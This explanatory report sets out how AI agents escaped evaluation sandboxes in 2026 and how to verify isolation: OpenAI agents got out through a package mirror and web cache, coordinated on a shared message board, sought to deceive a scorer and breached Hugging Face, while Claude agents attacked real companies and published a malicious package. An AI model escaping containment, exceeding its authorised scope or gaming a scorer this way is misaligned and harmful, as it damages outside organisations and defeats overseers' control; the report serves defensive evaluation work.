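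A cloud control interface is the API through which a customer creates servers, networks and permissions. Owners can find routes through it by checking the permissions attached to the machine that runs the sandbox, as well as those inside the sandbox. This kind of route is unusual because an agent that controls the interface can add edges that weren't there when the owners drew the graph. On 19 July, agents with stolen access tokens created load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, in OpenAI's public cloud, potentially exposing part of its internal research infrastructure to the internet. The graph should therefore include an edge for every connection the permissions allow, even if the connection doesn't exist yet.

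A name or address can also lead out of a test. Suppose an exercise includes a fictional company whose invented web address belongs to a real business. The agent reaches the practice target as long as the sandbox's internal directory answers the lookup. If that directory fails and the request goes to the public one, the agent reaches the business. Every web address, numerical address and package name in the task files needs to be checked for a real owner. Checking only at the time of writing isn't enough, because someone can register an unused name later. Numerical addresses can also clash inside an organisation, since many private networks use the same ranges. A practice server in the lab may have the same address as the payroll system in the office, and a new link between the two networks can make that address ambiguous.

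Links to suppliers and contractors are the hardest to find from technical records alone, because part of the route lies on somebody else's network. Contracts, invoices and lists of remote-support accounts can reveal these links, and might have revealed the contractor's line at Davis-Besse. Outside hosts belong on the list even when they serve only as practice targets. OpenAI's agents took over a test application that another organisation was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its platform had not been compromised.

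### What attack-graph tools compute

Drawing these routes by hand is slow, and security researchers have automated parts of the work since the 1990s. Phillips and Swiler introduced the term *attack graph* in 1998, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). In the original form, each node is a possible state of the whole system during an attack, and each edge is a step that changes the state. Later tools use more compact forms. One method described in *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) first computes a matrix of which resources can reach which others.

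MulVAL begins with a list of facts, such as which programs run on each machine, which known flaws they have and which connections the firewalls allow. It then applies general rules to these facts. Under one rule, an attacker who can send messages to a program with a certain type of flaw can run code with that program's permissions. Each conclusion becomes a new fact, and MulVAL keeps applying the rules until they produce nothing new. Finally, it compares what an attacker could access with a written policy of who may access what.

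MulVAL is fast because it assumes that an attacker never loses access already gained, so it derives each fact only once. On 2005 computers, the analysis took under four seconds for 1,000 machines and about 16 seconds for 2,000. These times exclude scanning the machines for flaws.

Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on part of a real network with about 700 users and found that one of four flaws on the workstations would let an outsider reach users' files. The other three were in the operating system's kernel and were useful only to someone who could already run code on the machine. Since only trusted users could do that, the administrators fixed only the first flaw, which avoided restarting the machines. Leaving kernel flaws unfixed for this reason would be a mistake in a sandbox, where the agent is meant to run code. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take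 control of the machine underneath their container.

The speed of these tools does not indicate their accuracy. Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with what human attackers achieved in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*. They built eight fictitious organisations with 199 machines in total and gave two teams of Swedish security specialists 48 hours to break in using public tools. The teams gained full control of 40 machines.

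| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Machines that the teams took over |
|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Full control impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The 74 machines that MulVAL marked as vulnerable but the teams didn't take over are weak evidence against it, because two more days or a better team might have changed the result. The 34 that it marked as safe but the teams did take over are a more serious problem, particularly for the owner of a sandbox. In all 34, the vulnerability scanner that supplied MulVAL's data had missed the flaw that the attackers used. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL still got 27 of the 34 wrong, because it underestimated how much control those flaws gave an attacker. With that corrected too, it predicted all 40 successful attacks.

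This was a single test of one tool, on machines much more out of date than a typical company's. But old, well-known flaws should have been easy for the tool to handle. The result suggests that an attack graph is better evidence that a route exists than that none does.

MulVAL also produced 495,360 attack paths for those 199 machines, too many for anyone to review. Paths multiply when each step can be made in several ways, much as routes multiply at a shared service. An inventory of a large environment is more manageable if it lists the edges that routes depend on, sorted by how many routes would break if each edge were removed.

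### What cloud reachability tools compute

In a public cloud, a customer's network is defined by settings that a program can read. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes Tiros, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that translates these settings into logical statements and works out which connections they allow, without sending any traffic. To find where someone could log in remotely, Tiros uses the rule that one machine can reach another if it can log in to it directly, or if it can reach a third machine that can reach the other. This is the same reasoning as following edges in a graph until no new machines turn up.

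The faster of two versions of the analysis took a median of 1.39 seconds on 10,000 customer networks that Backes and colleagues picked at random. In most of their artificial tests, it could also handle networks of 100,000 machines.

A customer can ask such a tool about one route or about all routes that break a rule. AWS's *Reachability Analyzer* (2026) describes a tool for the first kind of question. The customer names a source and a destination, and the tool shows a path between them or the component that blocks it. If there are several paths, it shows only the shortest, so the destination may still be reachable after the customer closes that one. Checking 40 sandboxes against 25 systems one pair at a time would take 1,000 analyses, and AWS charges for each.

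Network Access Analyzer comes closer to comparing the actual graph with the approved one. AWS's *What is Network Access Analyzer?* explains that customers state their access requirements and the tool looks for paths that don't meet them. But it returns a representative set of these paths, which may not include all of them. According to AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026), it also leaves out paths that go through the internet into a second network and paths that involve another account or region. A company that keeps its sandboxes and production systems in separate accounts as a precaution would therefore get no findings about links between them.

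Both tools cover only IPv4. Network Access Analyzer ignores firewall rules, so it may report paths that a firewall blocks. Reachability Analyzer handles many firewall rules but not lists of permitted domain names, which many sandbox allowlists use. For networks that combine a cloud with an organisation's own equipment, Batfish's *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* demonstrates a tool that traces traffic across both.

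### Routes that the tools miss

A tool that traces network traffic would probably have reported that OpenAI's sandboxes could not reach the internet through the mirror. That is correct for network traffic, because a request from the container ends at the mirror, which then sends its own request. Tracing any single message therefore shows only part of the route.

Unknown software flaws are missing from every tool's data, but an owner can allow for them. MulVAL can add an invented flaw to each program in turn and check whether the policy still holds. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, this took 12 seconds with one flaw at a time and 273 seconds with two at a time, which covers 190 pairs of programs. An owner can do the same with a hand-drawn graph by assuming that agents fully control each shared service and then following its edges. In the six-node example, the owner would find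 that agents could reach the internet, the build server and the database, without needing to know what the flaw might be. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has adopted this principle in its new research architecture, which allows for the possibility that any single workload, service or machine is compromised.

These tools don't search files for credentials. The AWS tools analyse network settings, and MulVAL relies on an administrator to enter which person has which account. In the six-node example, all three would miss the deployment key unless someone entered it. Separate programs can search files for anything that resembles a key, but someone still has to find out what each key opens.

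Undocumented links are harder to find, since a tool that reads settings can only analyse the settings it receives. Traffic records help, but they show only the links used during the period they cover. A supplier's account for emergency repairs might not appear for a year. Only the people who maintain the equipment may know about it, so the inventory has to include conversations with them. A team can rerun the other checks automatically after every change, but not these conversations.

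## Checking that a test environment is closed before agents run in it

A list of routes to the outside, drawn up from settings and documents, can be wrong about which routes are open. Testers can check directly by trying to connect to the outside before any agent runs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in an environment built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. The environment was connected to the internet, though both companies thought it wasn't, and agents running Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

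On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which a total of six runs reached three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, after the company found transcripts that its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs.

All seven were capture-the-flag exercises. In the prompt, Anthropic told the agents they were in a simulation without internet access, but didn't tell them which systems belonged to the exercise. Internet access was on because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the agents had plenty of time to find the connection.

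### The four incidents at Anthropic

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent attacked the practice target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched for anything else that belonged to the company. A real company had a nearly identical name and a website the agent could reach. The agent noted that the site was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because of the name and because the exercise network was connected to it.

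In four runs, the agent attacked the same company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the closely studied run, it also downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. The agent did not stop in any of the four runs when it recognised that the system was real.

Claude Mythos 5 was attacking a different fictional company when it found a document about a Python package that employees regularly installed. Nobody had registered that package on PyPI. The agent had already reached the internet with credentials it found in the exercise, so it published a malicious package under that name and waited for the fictional company to install it. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One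 of these companies leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into the company's live database.

Early in the run, the agent reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet around it was simulated, and later took the security companies' scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. It looked for money to pay for the phone number it needed to open an email account. The agent never stopped, and was preparing another package when the session timed out.

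The third agent ran on an internal research model with roughly the abilities of Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down on schedule after 24 hours, while the agent was still working on it. The agent could reach the internet through the practice machines, so it looked for the target there. It spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) considering whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then scanned about 9,000 targets and assumed the machines near its own were other contestants' practice targets. The agent broke into one company's system, downloaded files and left a remote-control script. When it recognised the company's name, it declared the system out of scope and stopped without being told to.

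In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave its practice target the same address as another machine, which broke the target. The agent recognised that the task had become impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it from doing so. It then left the test environment the same way the research model had and found a machine belonging to an outside organisation. It gained administrator access to that machine, changed settings and read one person's personal information. In its written reasoning, the agent mostly treated the machine as part of the exercise, and it continued until its budget ran out.

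### What Irregular and the other developers disclosed

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the company with the shared name. Irregular had searched for existing companies and websites before choosing the name, but missed a little-known domain. Models from several of its customers then attacked that domain, and one moved on to a similarly named site, where it obtained publicly posted credentials. Opus 4.7 found traces of earlier visitors in the real company's system, including a user called "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects other AI agents left these traces.

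Meta confirmed in early August that a misconfiguration by its evaluator caused an incident with its model Muse Spark, according to EDRM (2026), an organisation for specialists in electronic legal evidence. A spokesperson for Irregular, the evaluator, called the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but wouldn't say whether other clients had the problem, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google also had the problem. Irregular had told all four developers in late July, and Google was the last to go public, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

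The accounts differ on how far the fault extended. Irregular attributes it to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three July incidents, and the January incident happened in another. Irregular may have meant only the case that several customers shared. Withdrawing the scenario would be enough if it alone was at fault, but if the environment was open, every scenario in it needs a test. Anthropic's details suggest that the environment was open, because agents got out in exercises that had nothing to do with the shared name.

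Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said on 3 November that the isolation controls had not been set up as intended, and blamed human error and time pressure. He said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* adds that he had disclosed few technical details, so it remains unclear which setting was wrong and which company should have changed it. The time pressure is easy to believe, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. Rasmussen expected defences to weaken under this sort of deadline.

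Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said Irregular's report was heavy on "marketing spin" and that its ambiguous wording made several compromises sound like one. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) repeats his comments from The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, may provide an independent account of the incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR published a report on Anthropic in early November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this was separate from the incident investigation. No findings from that investigation had appeared by then.

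### Whether the setup or the models failed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure occurs when a model acts against its developer's intentions because of how it learned to behave. Anthropic reasoned that it had told the models to attack and told them there was no internet, so they arguably had good reason to assume that whatever they found was part of the exercise.

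Critics object to this on two grounds. BTW Media, a technology news site, argues that tests should restart only when the network, identities, scope and monitoring keep an agent away from any unauthorised system, whether or not the model can tell that the system is real. Others hold that a model which recognises a real system should leave it alone, however the test is set up.

By September, Anthropic had moved towards the second objection. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. It now found two alignment problems, which it called biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way lets the task continue) and recklessness (a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task).

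Much of the evidence comes from replays, in which researchers restarted a transcript at a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen and recorded what it did next. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays, as often as without that evidence. If it had attacked because it believed the internet was fake, the evidence should have held it back. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

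Mythos 5 could also read the evidence correctly. Fresh copies of the model, shown each result from the incident separately, judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic's July explanation therefore fits this case poorly.

It fits Opus 4.7 better, though its mistake was about permission. The model took action against the real company in 69 per cent of unedited replays and in 67 per cent of replays where researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A banner prohibiting access reduced this to 23 per cent, and a note from the operator saying the same reduced it to zero. A clear statement of scope might have prevented the attack. The model could also have asked, but it raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5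 per cent of replays.

BTW Media is right about containment, because a model's judgement can't serve as a barrier. The research model looks like the best case for trusting that judgement, since it stopped by itself, and Anthropic took some encouragement from this in July. But when researchers replayed the run from the moment the company's name appeared, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts.

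Newer models do better, but not well enough to change that. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded the setting was fake.

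A closed network would have prevented all four incidents, however the models interpreted their surroundings, and Anthropic believes this too. The open network is therefore the first thing to fix, but the models were also at fault. Any test environment may have a route out that its owners missed, and the damage then depends partly on how the agent behaves.

### A written agreement about closed routes

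According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. With a few additions, these practices form a series of checks that an environment must pass before the first run.

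The procedure begins with a written agreement, because two companies can each assume that the other has closed a route. SP 800-47, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives guidance on agreements between organisations that exchange information. Such agreements typically describe the connection and assign responsibilities to each side. They cover connections that both sides want, so an agreement about a sandbox also has to list the ones that must not exist. It might state, for example, that the evaluator's network engineer closes internet access from the practice targets and that somebody at the developer checks that it is closed.

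The agreement has to cover each exercise separately. Irregular sometimes provides controlled internet access on purpose, because real attackers use it and a test without it may be unrealistic. So an engineer who finds an open connection can't tell from the connection alone whether it is a mistake. Irregular plans to document each challenge's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers.

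Legal responsibility is another reason to write down who does what. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, argues that prosecutors must investigate once a hacked organisation files a criminal complaint, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. He was speaking generally, and the rules differ between countries.

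An agreement might have exposed the misunderstanding behind all four incidents, but it doesn't ensure that anyone configures the firewall correctly. According to Lahav, somebody failed to set up the controls as intended, which can happen even with a perfect agreement.

### Connection attempts from every machine

The agents at Anthropic had three ways out of the test environment. Opus 4.7's container had direct internet access, Mythos 5 used credentials from the exercise, and the other two models went through practice machines. A tester who tried to connect only from the agent's own container would have found the direct access and probably missed the other two routes. The tester has to try from every machine in the exercise and use every credential that the agent could find there.

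An agent that takes over a practice target, as it is supposed to, can reach whatever that target can reach. The targets are easy to forget when checking the environment because they are there to be attacked.

The safest destination for these attempts is an outside server that the tester owns, because a connection then harms nobody and the server's log records it. The tester should try both the server's name and its numerical address, over IPv4 and IPv6. For 12 machines, that makes 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 attempts, which a script can make in minutes. Testing credentials as well would add more attempts. The same script should also run on a machine that is allowed to connect. If it fails there too, the script is broken, and its results don't show whether the test environment is closed.

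Rehearsing the exercise with an agent is a poor substitute for attempting connections directly, which reveals an open route whether or not an agent would have found it. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so a few hundred rehearsals would probably have missed them.

Anthropic also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to get out. The tester tells it to stop and report if it succeeds, and people supervise it closely. The trial runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. It could uncover a software flaw like the one in OpenAI's mirror, which a list of connection attempts would miss. If the model doesn't get out, that shows only that it didn't find a way in the time it had.

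Anthropic's own sandboxes had mistakes like those in Irregular's environment. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandboxes.

### Names and addresses that nobody else can own

Naming a fictional company with a domain reserved by internet standards is safer than relying on a search like Irregular's, which missed a real domain. RFC 2606 reserves the domain endings .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost, so nobody can register a public website under them. RFC 5737 sets aside three blocks of 256 IP addresses for documentation. An exercise that uses these names and addresses can't accidentally direct an agent to somebody's live system.

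Using a domain ending like .example isn't enough on its own. An agent that fails to break into a company under .example may look for the same name under .com, much as Opus 4.7 searched beyond its target. The name itself also needs to be unusual, and someone has to search for it again before each evaluation.

Reserved domain endings also make an exercise look artificial, and developers want realistic details so that the results reflect what a model could do in practice. If a test needs a believable domain, the organiser can register one and keep it registered for as long as anyone uses the exercise.

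These precautions would probably have prevented the attack on the company with the shared name, but none of the other three. Anthropic isn't sure whether publishing a package was the intended solution to the Mythos 5 exercise. If it was, the exercise needed its own package registry to keep uploads inside the test environment.

### A prompt that states the true scope

Anthropic now asks for prompts that list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It wants the limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if somebody has left the network open. A claim like "You do not have internet access" may be false, and an agent that accepts it can then treat the real internet as a simulation, as two of the models did.

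The Opus 4.7 replays suggest that this can help a great deal, but the evidence from Mythos 5 is less encouraging. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to contact only the systems in its task, it stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier.

That run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction in the opening prompt would have been far back in the model's context by the end. The researchers added their reminders after the attack was under way, and the same words might work better at the start. Still, an accurate statement of scope is better treated as a way to reduce attempts than as a way to block them.

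### A task that the agent can finish or abandon

Because impossible tasks encourage agents to look elsewhere, Anthropic asks its partners to confirm beforehand that each challenge can be solved in principle.

That check would not have caught the two incidents in which the target failed, because both targets worked at the start. The research model's target was set to run for 24 hours, but runs in these tests could involve up to 34 hours of work. Opus 4.6 broke its own target. The organiser has to make sure the target will outlast the run, and set the harness to end the run if the target stops responding.

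The agent also needs a way to end the task if the environment fails. In one experiment, Anthropic gave the research model a command for this and promised no penalty for using it. The model used it in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Opus 4.6 already had such a command, but it didn't work, which someone could have discovered by trying it once before the evaluation.

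The table estimates which checks would have prevented which crossings, assuming that somebody had acted on the results.

| Check | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written agreement on who closes each route | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Connection attempts from the agent's container only | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Connection attempts from every machine, with every credential | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
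| Reserved and unusual company name | Probably | No | No | No |
| True scope in the prompt | Probably | Unclear | Possibly | Unclear |
| Run ends if the target fails | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Working command for giving up | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Probably |

### A signed result before the first run

Somebody with the authority to cancel the evaluation should sign the result. The record should include the configuration version, the machines and credentials that the tester used, and the time and outcome of each attempt. If a connection is open on purpose, as in AISI's tests, the record should also give the reason for it and the name of the person who approved it.

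The person who signs off on the configuration shouldn't be the one who has to deliver the results in 48 hours. Anthropic wants its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, so last month's signature doesn't count, even for the same exercise. The harness can enforce this by starting only if it finds a signed record that matches the current configuration. Someone in a hurry would then have to override the check deliberately and under their own name.

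## Supplying software to sandboxes through shared services

A sandbox can pass a connection test and still have a way out through a service that its agents are supposed to use. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent then reached the internet through the package mirror, which it was allowed to contact and which had its own internet connection.

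### Why OpenAI's sandboxes had a mirror

The mirror ran JFrog's Artifactory software on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI wanted containers to install packages without contacting public registries directly, and says the mirror also made the environment more reliable. The network controls were supposed to block traffic to prohibited destinations and let staff trace traffic to the model that sent it.

A mirror is an improvement on letting every container contact the public registries, because a security team with 10,000 containers can watch the outside traffic of one server instead of 10,000 machines. But the separation between containers then depends on how that server handles requests from inside. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning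 and collaboration* (2026), they write that, as they understand it, Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users apart. Agents could notice one another's package requests before any of them tried to communicate.

A cache can't easily avoid this, because it saves work by letting one user's request affect what the next user receives. If 10,000 runs each need the same 200 megabytes of packages, a shared cache downloads them once. Separate caches would hide the runs from one another but would download two terabytes in total.

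### From a stray file to the internet

According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to the mirror on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which its sandbox couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent worked on it for a long time, tried and failed to make the mirror fetch the documents, and left a file behind in the process.

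The agent that left a note on 12 May asking for a missing file was in much the same position. A day later, another agent in the same experiment needed the same file. It could read the web through OpenAI's central cache, and it searched Hugging Face with an access token that somebody had left in public. Meanwhile, other agents had begun to find notes in the mirror and add their own, using the shared credential.

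By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, partly with information from these notes, though OpenAI's chronology gives both 26 May and 4 June as the date of the first request to an arbitrary outside address. Other agents got out through the web cache, also on 26 May, so two shared services had become routes out within hours of each other. The agents that used the web cache found six more publicly available Hugging Face tokens and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

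On 26 June, agents used another flaw in the mirror to make themselves administrators, and they were soon running their own code on it. Their activity overloaded the mirror, which went down late on 4 July, 39 days after the first outside access. Warning signs had appeared for weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but only the outage prompted a repair.

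### The repair and what followed

OpenAI took the mirror offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt copy online at 01:16 UTC the next day. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the part of the mirror that had given agents administrator rights, restricted the kinds of request agents could send, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Around midday on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed.

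Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again and opened a public bug-tracking page. This was almost 47 hours after the rebuild, but the repair probably blocked these agents for much less time, because the earliest July run that Wijk and colleagues examined had begun only about three hours earlier, at around 21:00 on 7 July.

Agents were leaving each other notes again the same day. The main message board started at about 23:00 UTC, when an agent that had judged its task impossible asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

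The board let agents do things together that they probably couldn't have done alone. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the task, because the results would help the others. When one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, others copied the technique. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part in it.

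On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems using credentials left in public and flaws in the company's own software. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five datasets, all apparently related to the tests, as the only customer content the agents accessed. The daily totals in that timeline add up to 17,613 actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI connected it to its own tests four days later.

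The mirror was also a route into OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July, agents exploited another flaw in it and stole the key it used to sign credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache, which kept files from one run to the next. They used it to become administrators again. Agents that day also reached the cloud service where OpenAI kept its passwords and keys, and read 956 of them.

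### Why the repair left the route open

The July repair dealt with the intruder with administrator rights that responders had found. The table lists how the repair affected each thing the agents had relied on.

| What the agents relied on | After the repair |
|---|---|
| The container's link to the mirror | Still open, for fewer kinds of request |
| The mirror's link to the internet | Still open |
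| The flaw that gave administrator rights | Closed |
| The shared credential | Gone from new workloads |
| A place to leave notes | Empty, but agents could still write folder names |
| Habits that the model had learned in training | Unchanged |

A route from the sandbox to the internet needs only the links in the first two rows, plus a flaw that lets agents misuse the second link. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that a later release of Artifactory fixed eight flaws that OpenAI staff were credited with finding. The agents may not have used all eight, but the number suggests how many flaws were still undiscovered in early July.

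Suppose a mirror has eight flaws that would each let an agent out, and agents have a 20 per cent chance of finding any given one within a week. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 per cent. Fixing one flaw reduces that chance to 79 per cent. If the mirror is cut off from the internet, an agent that takes it over still can't get any further, so the number of flaws no longer matters for this route.

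The three failed attempts on 6 July showed only that the methods tried did not work. A better test would have been to log in to the mirror's server and try to open an outside web page from there. If the page loads, any agent that takes over the mirror can also reach the internet, and the tester can learn this without knowing which flaw the agent would use.

OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the July activity during the weeks when agents could use the old message board and reach the internet. Rebuilding the mirror deleted the agents' notes but not what the model had learned. In one of the training runs that produced the model, agents probed their environment more often over time. This does not show whether a model trained with a closed mirror would have left the mirror alone in July, but a team that finds an open route during training should probably treat the resulting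 model as more likely to look for another.

Patching the flaw, cancelling the credentials and rebuilding the server is a sensible response to most intrusions, because the intruder then has to start again from outside. But these agents didn't have to get back in, because OpenAI started tens of thousands of new ones within a few days, and the new ones could reach the same service.

### What drove the agents to search

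The July tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to obtain hidden text. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Participation in the board also rose with reasoning effort, which is roughly the amount of text a model generates while working on a problem. OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products offer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to agents that used extremely high reasoning effort.

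Neither correlation proves that hopeless tasks made agents break the rules. Agents stop when they solve their task, so those that can't solve it run longer and have more time to find the board. If every agent had a 1 per cent chance of finding the board in any hour, whatever its task, about 10 per cent would have found it after 10 hours and 38 per cent after 48 hours. Participation would then rise with effort even if agents grew no more inclined to misbehave as they ran. Comparing the rates per hour would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI's published comparison is by level of effort.

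The 93 per cent figure also measures what agents discussed, not which agents went looking. Much of the board was about faking a solution, and an agent that could solve its task had little reason to ask about that, even if it had found the board as easily as the others.

An unsolved task may still be possible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in ExploitGym can't be exploited through the specified weakness. That would be 269 to 359 of the 898 tasks, but only 198 are counted as unsolved. If both figures are right, at least 71 of the tasks counted as solved were impossible to solve as intended, and some model must have obtained the answers in another way. OpenAI's division into solved and unsolved tasks would then be only a rough guide to which tasks were impossible.

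A hopeless task isn't enough to make an agent use the board. If 20,000 agents had been spread evenly over the benchmark, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, nearly four times as many as used the board. The kind of model probably mattered too. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. But they looked only at agents that had used the board or taken part in the intrusion, so they couldn't compare them with the many thousands that had done neither.

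The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of a causal link. In May, two agents turned to the mirror after finding that they couldn't get a file they needed, and the agent that started the main board in July had first concluded that its task had no solution. Such reasoning can mislead, as Anthropic found with its own models. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Still, all three agents had run into an obstacle first, which fits the correlations.

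The agents kept going after they had an answer, and impossible tasks don't explain why. Within hours of starting the main board, they had worked out how to produce the correct hidden text for any task. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the text without checking how they had obtained it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check this, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it.

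Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was the main reason the agents attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions. The difference matters for prevention because making every task solvable removes the need to cheat but doesn't correct a false belief about the scoring. Telling the agents how the scorer worked might have prevented the attack, but it would have spoiled the results.

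OpenAI can't simply delete the 198 unsolved tasks, because a benchmark needs tasks that current models fail in order to measure later models' progress. It can remove those shown to be impossible. For the rest, it is changing its training to reward models that identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop.

### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy for a mirror like OpenAI's removes a different link, so some of them would have done little in July.

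| Remedy | Link it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirror | Container to mirror | Other shared services, such as a web cache | Agents can't install anything from it |
| All packages in the container image | Container to mirror during the run | The servers that build and store images | Large images, and tasks that fail because a package is missing |
| Read-only copy with no internet side | Mirror to internet, and agents' normal means of writing to the mirror | Flaws in the copy's software, and its links to internal systems | Somebody must choose and update the packages |
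| One credential per run | One run's access to another run's files | Mirror to internet | A service to issue and cancel credentials |
| Two independent network layers | Any link that either layer blocks | Whatever both layers permit | Two sets of rules to maintain |
| Boundaries that workloads can't change | Workload to network settings | Links that already exist | Slower changes for engineers |

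After discovering the intrusion, OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to the mirror on 20 July and later removed the mirror from that environment. It also cut private links to the web cache and initially blocked all outgoing traffic. Closing only the mirror would have left open the web cache, which agents had used to get out in May.

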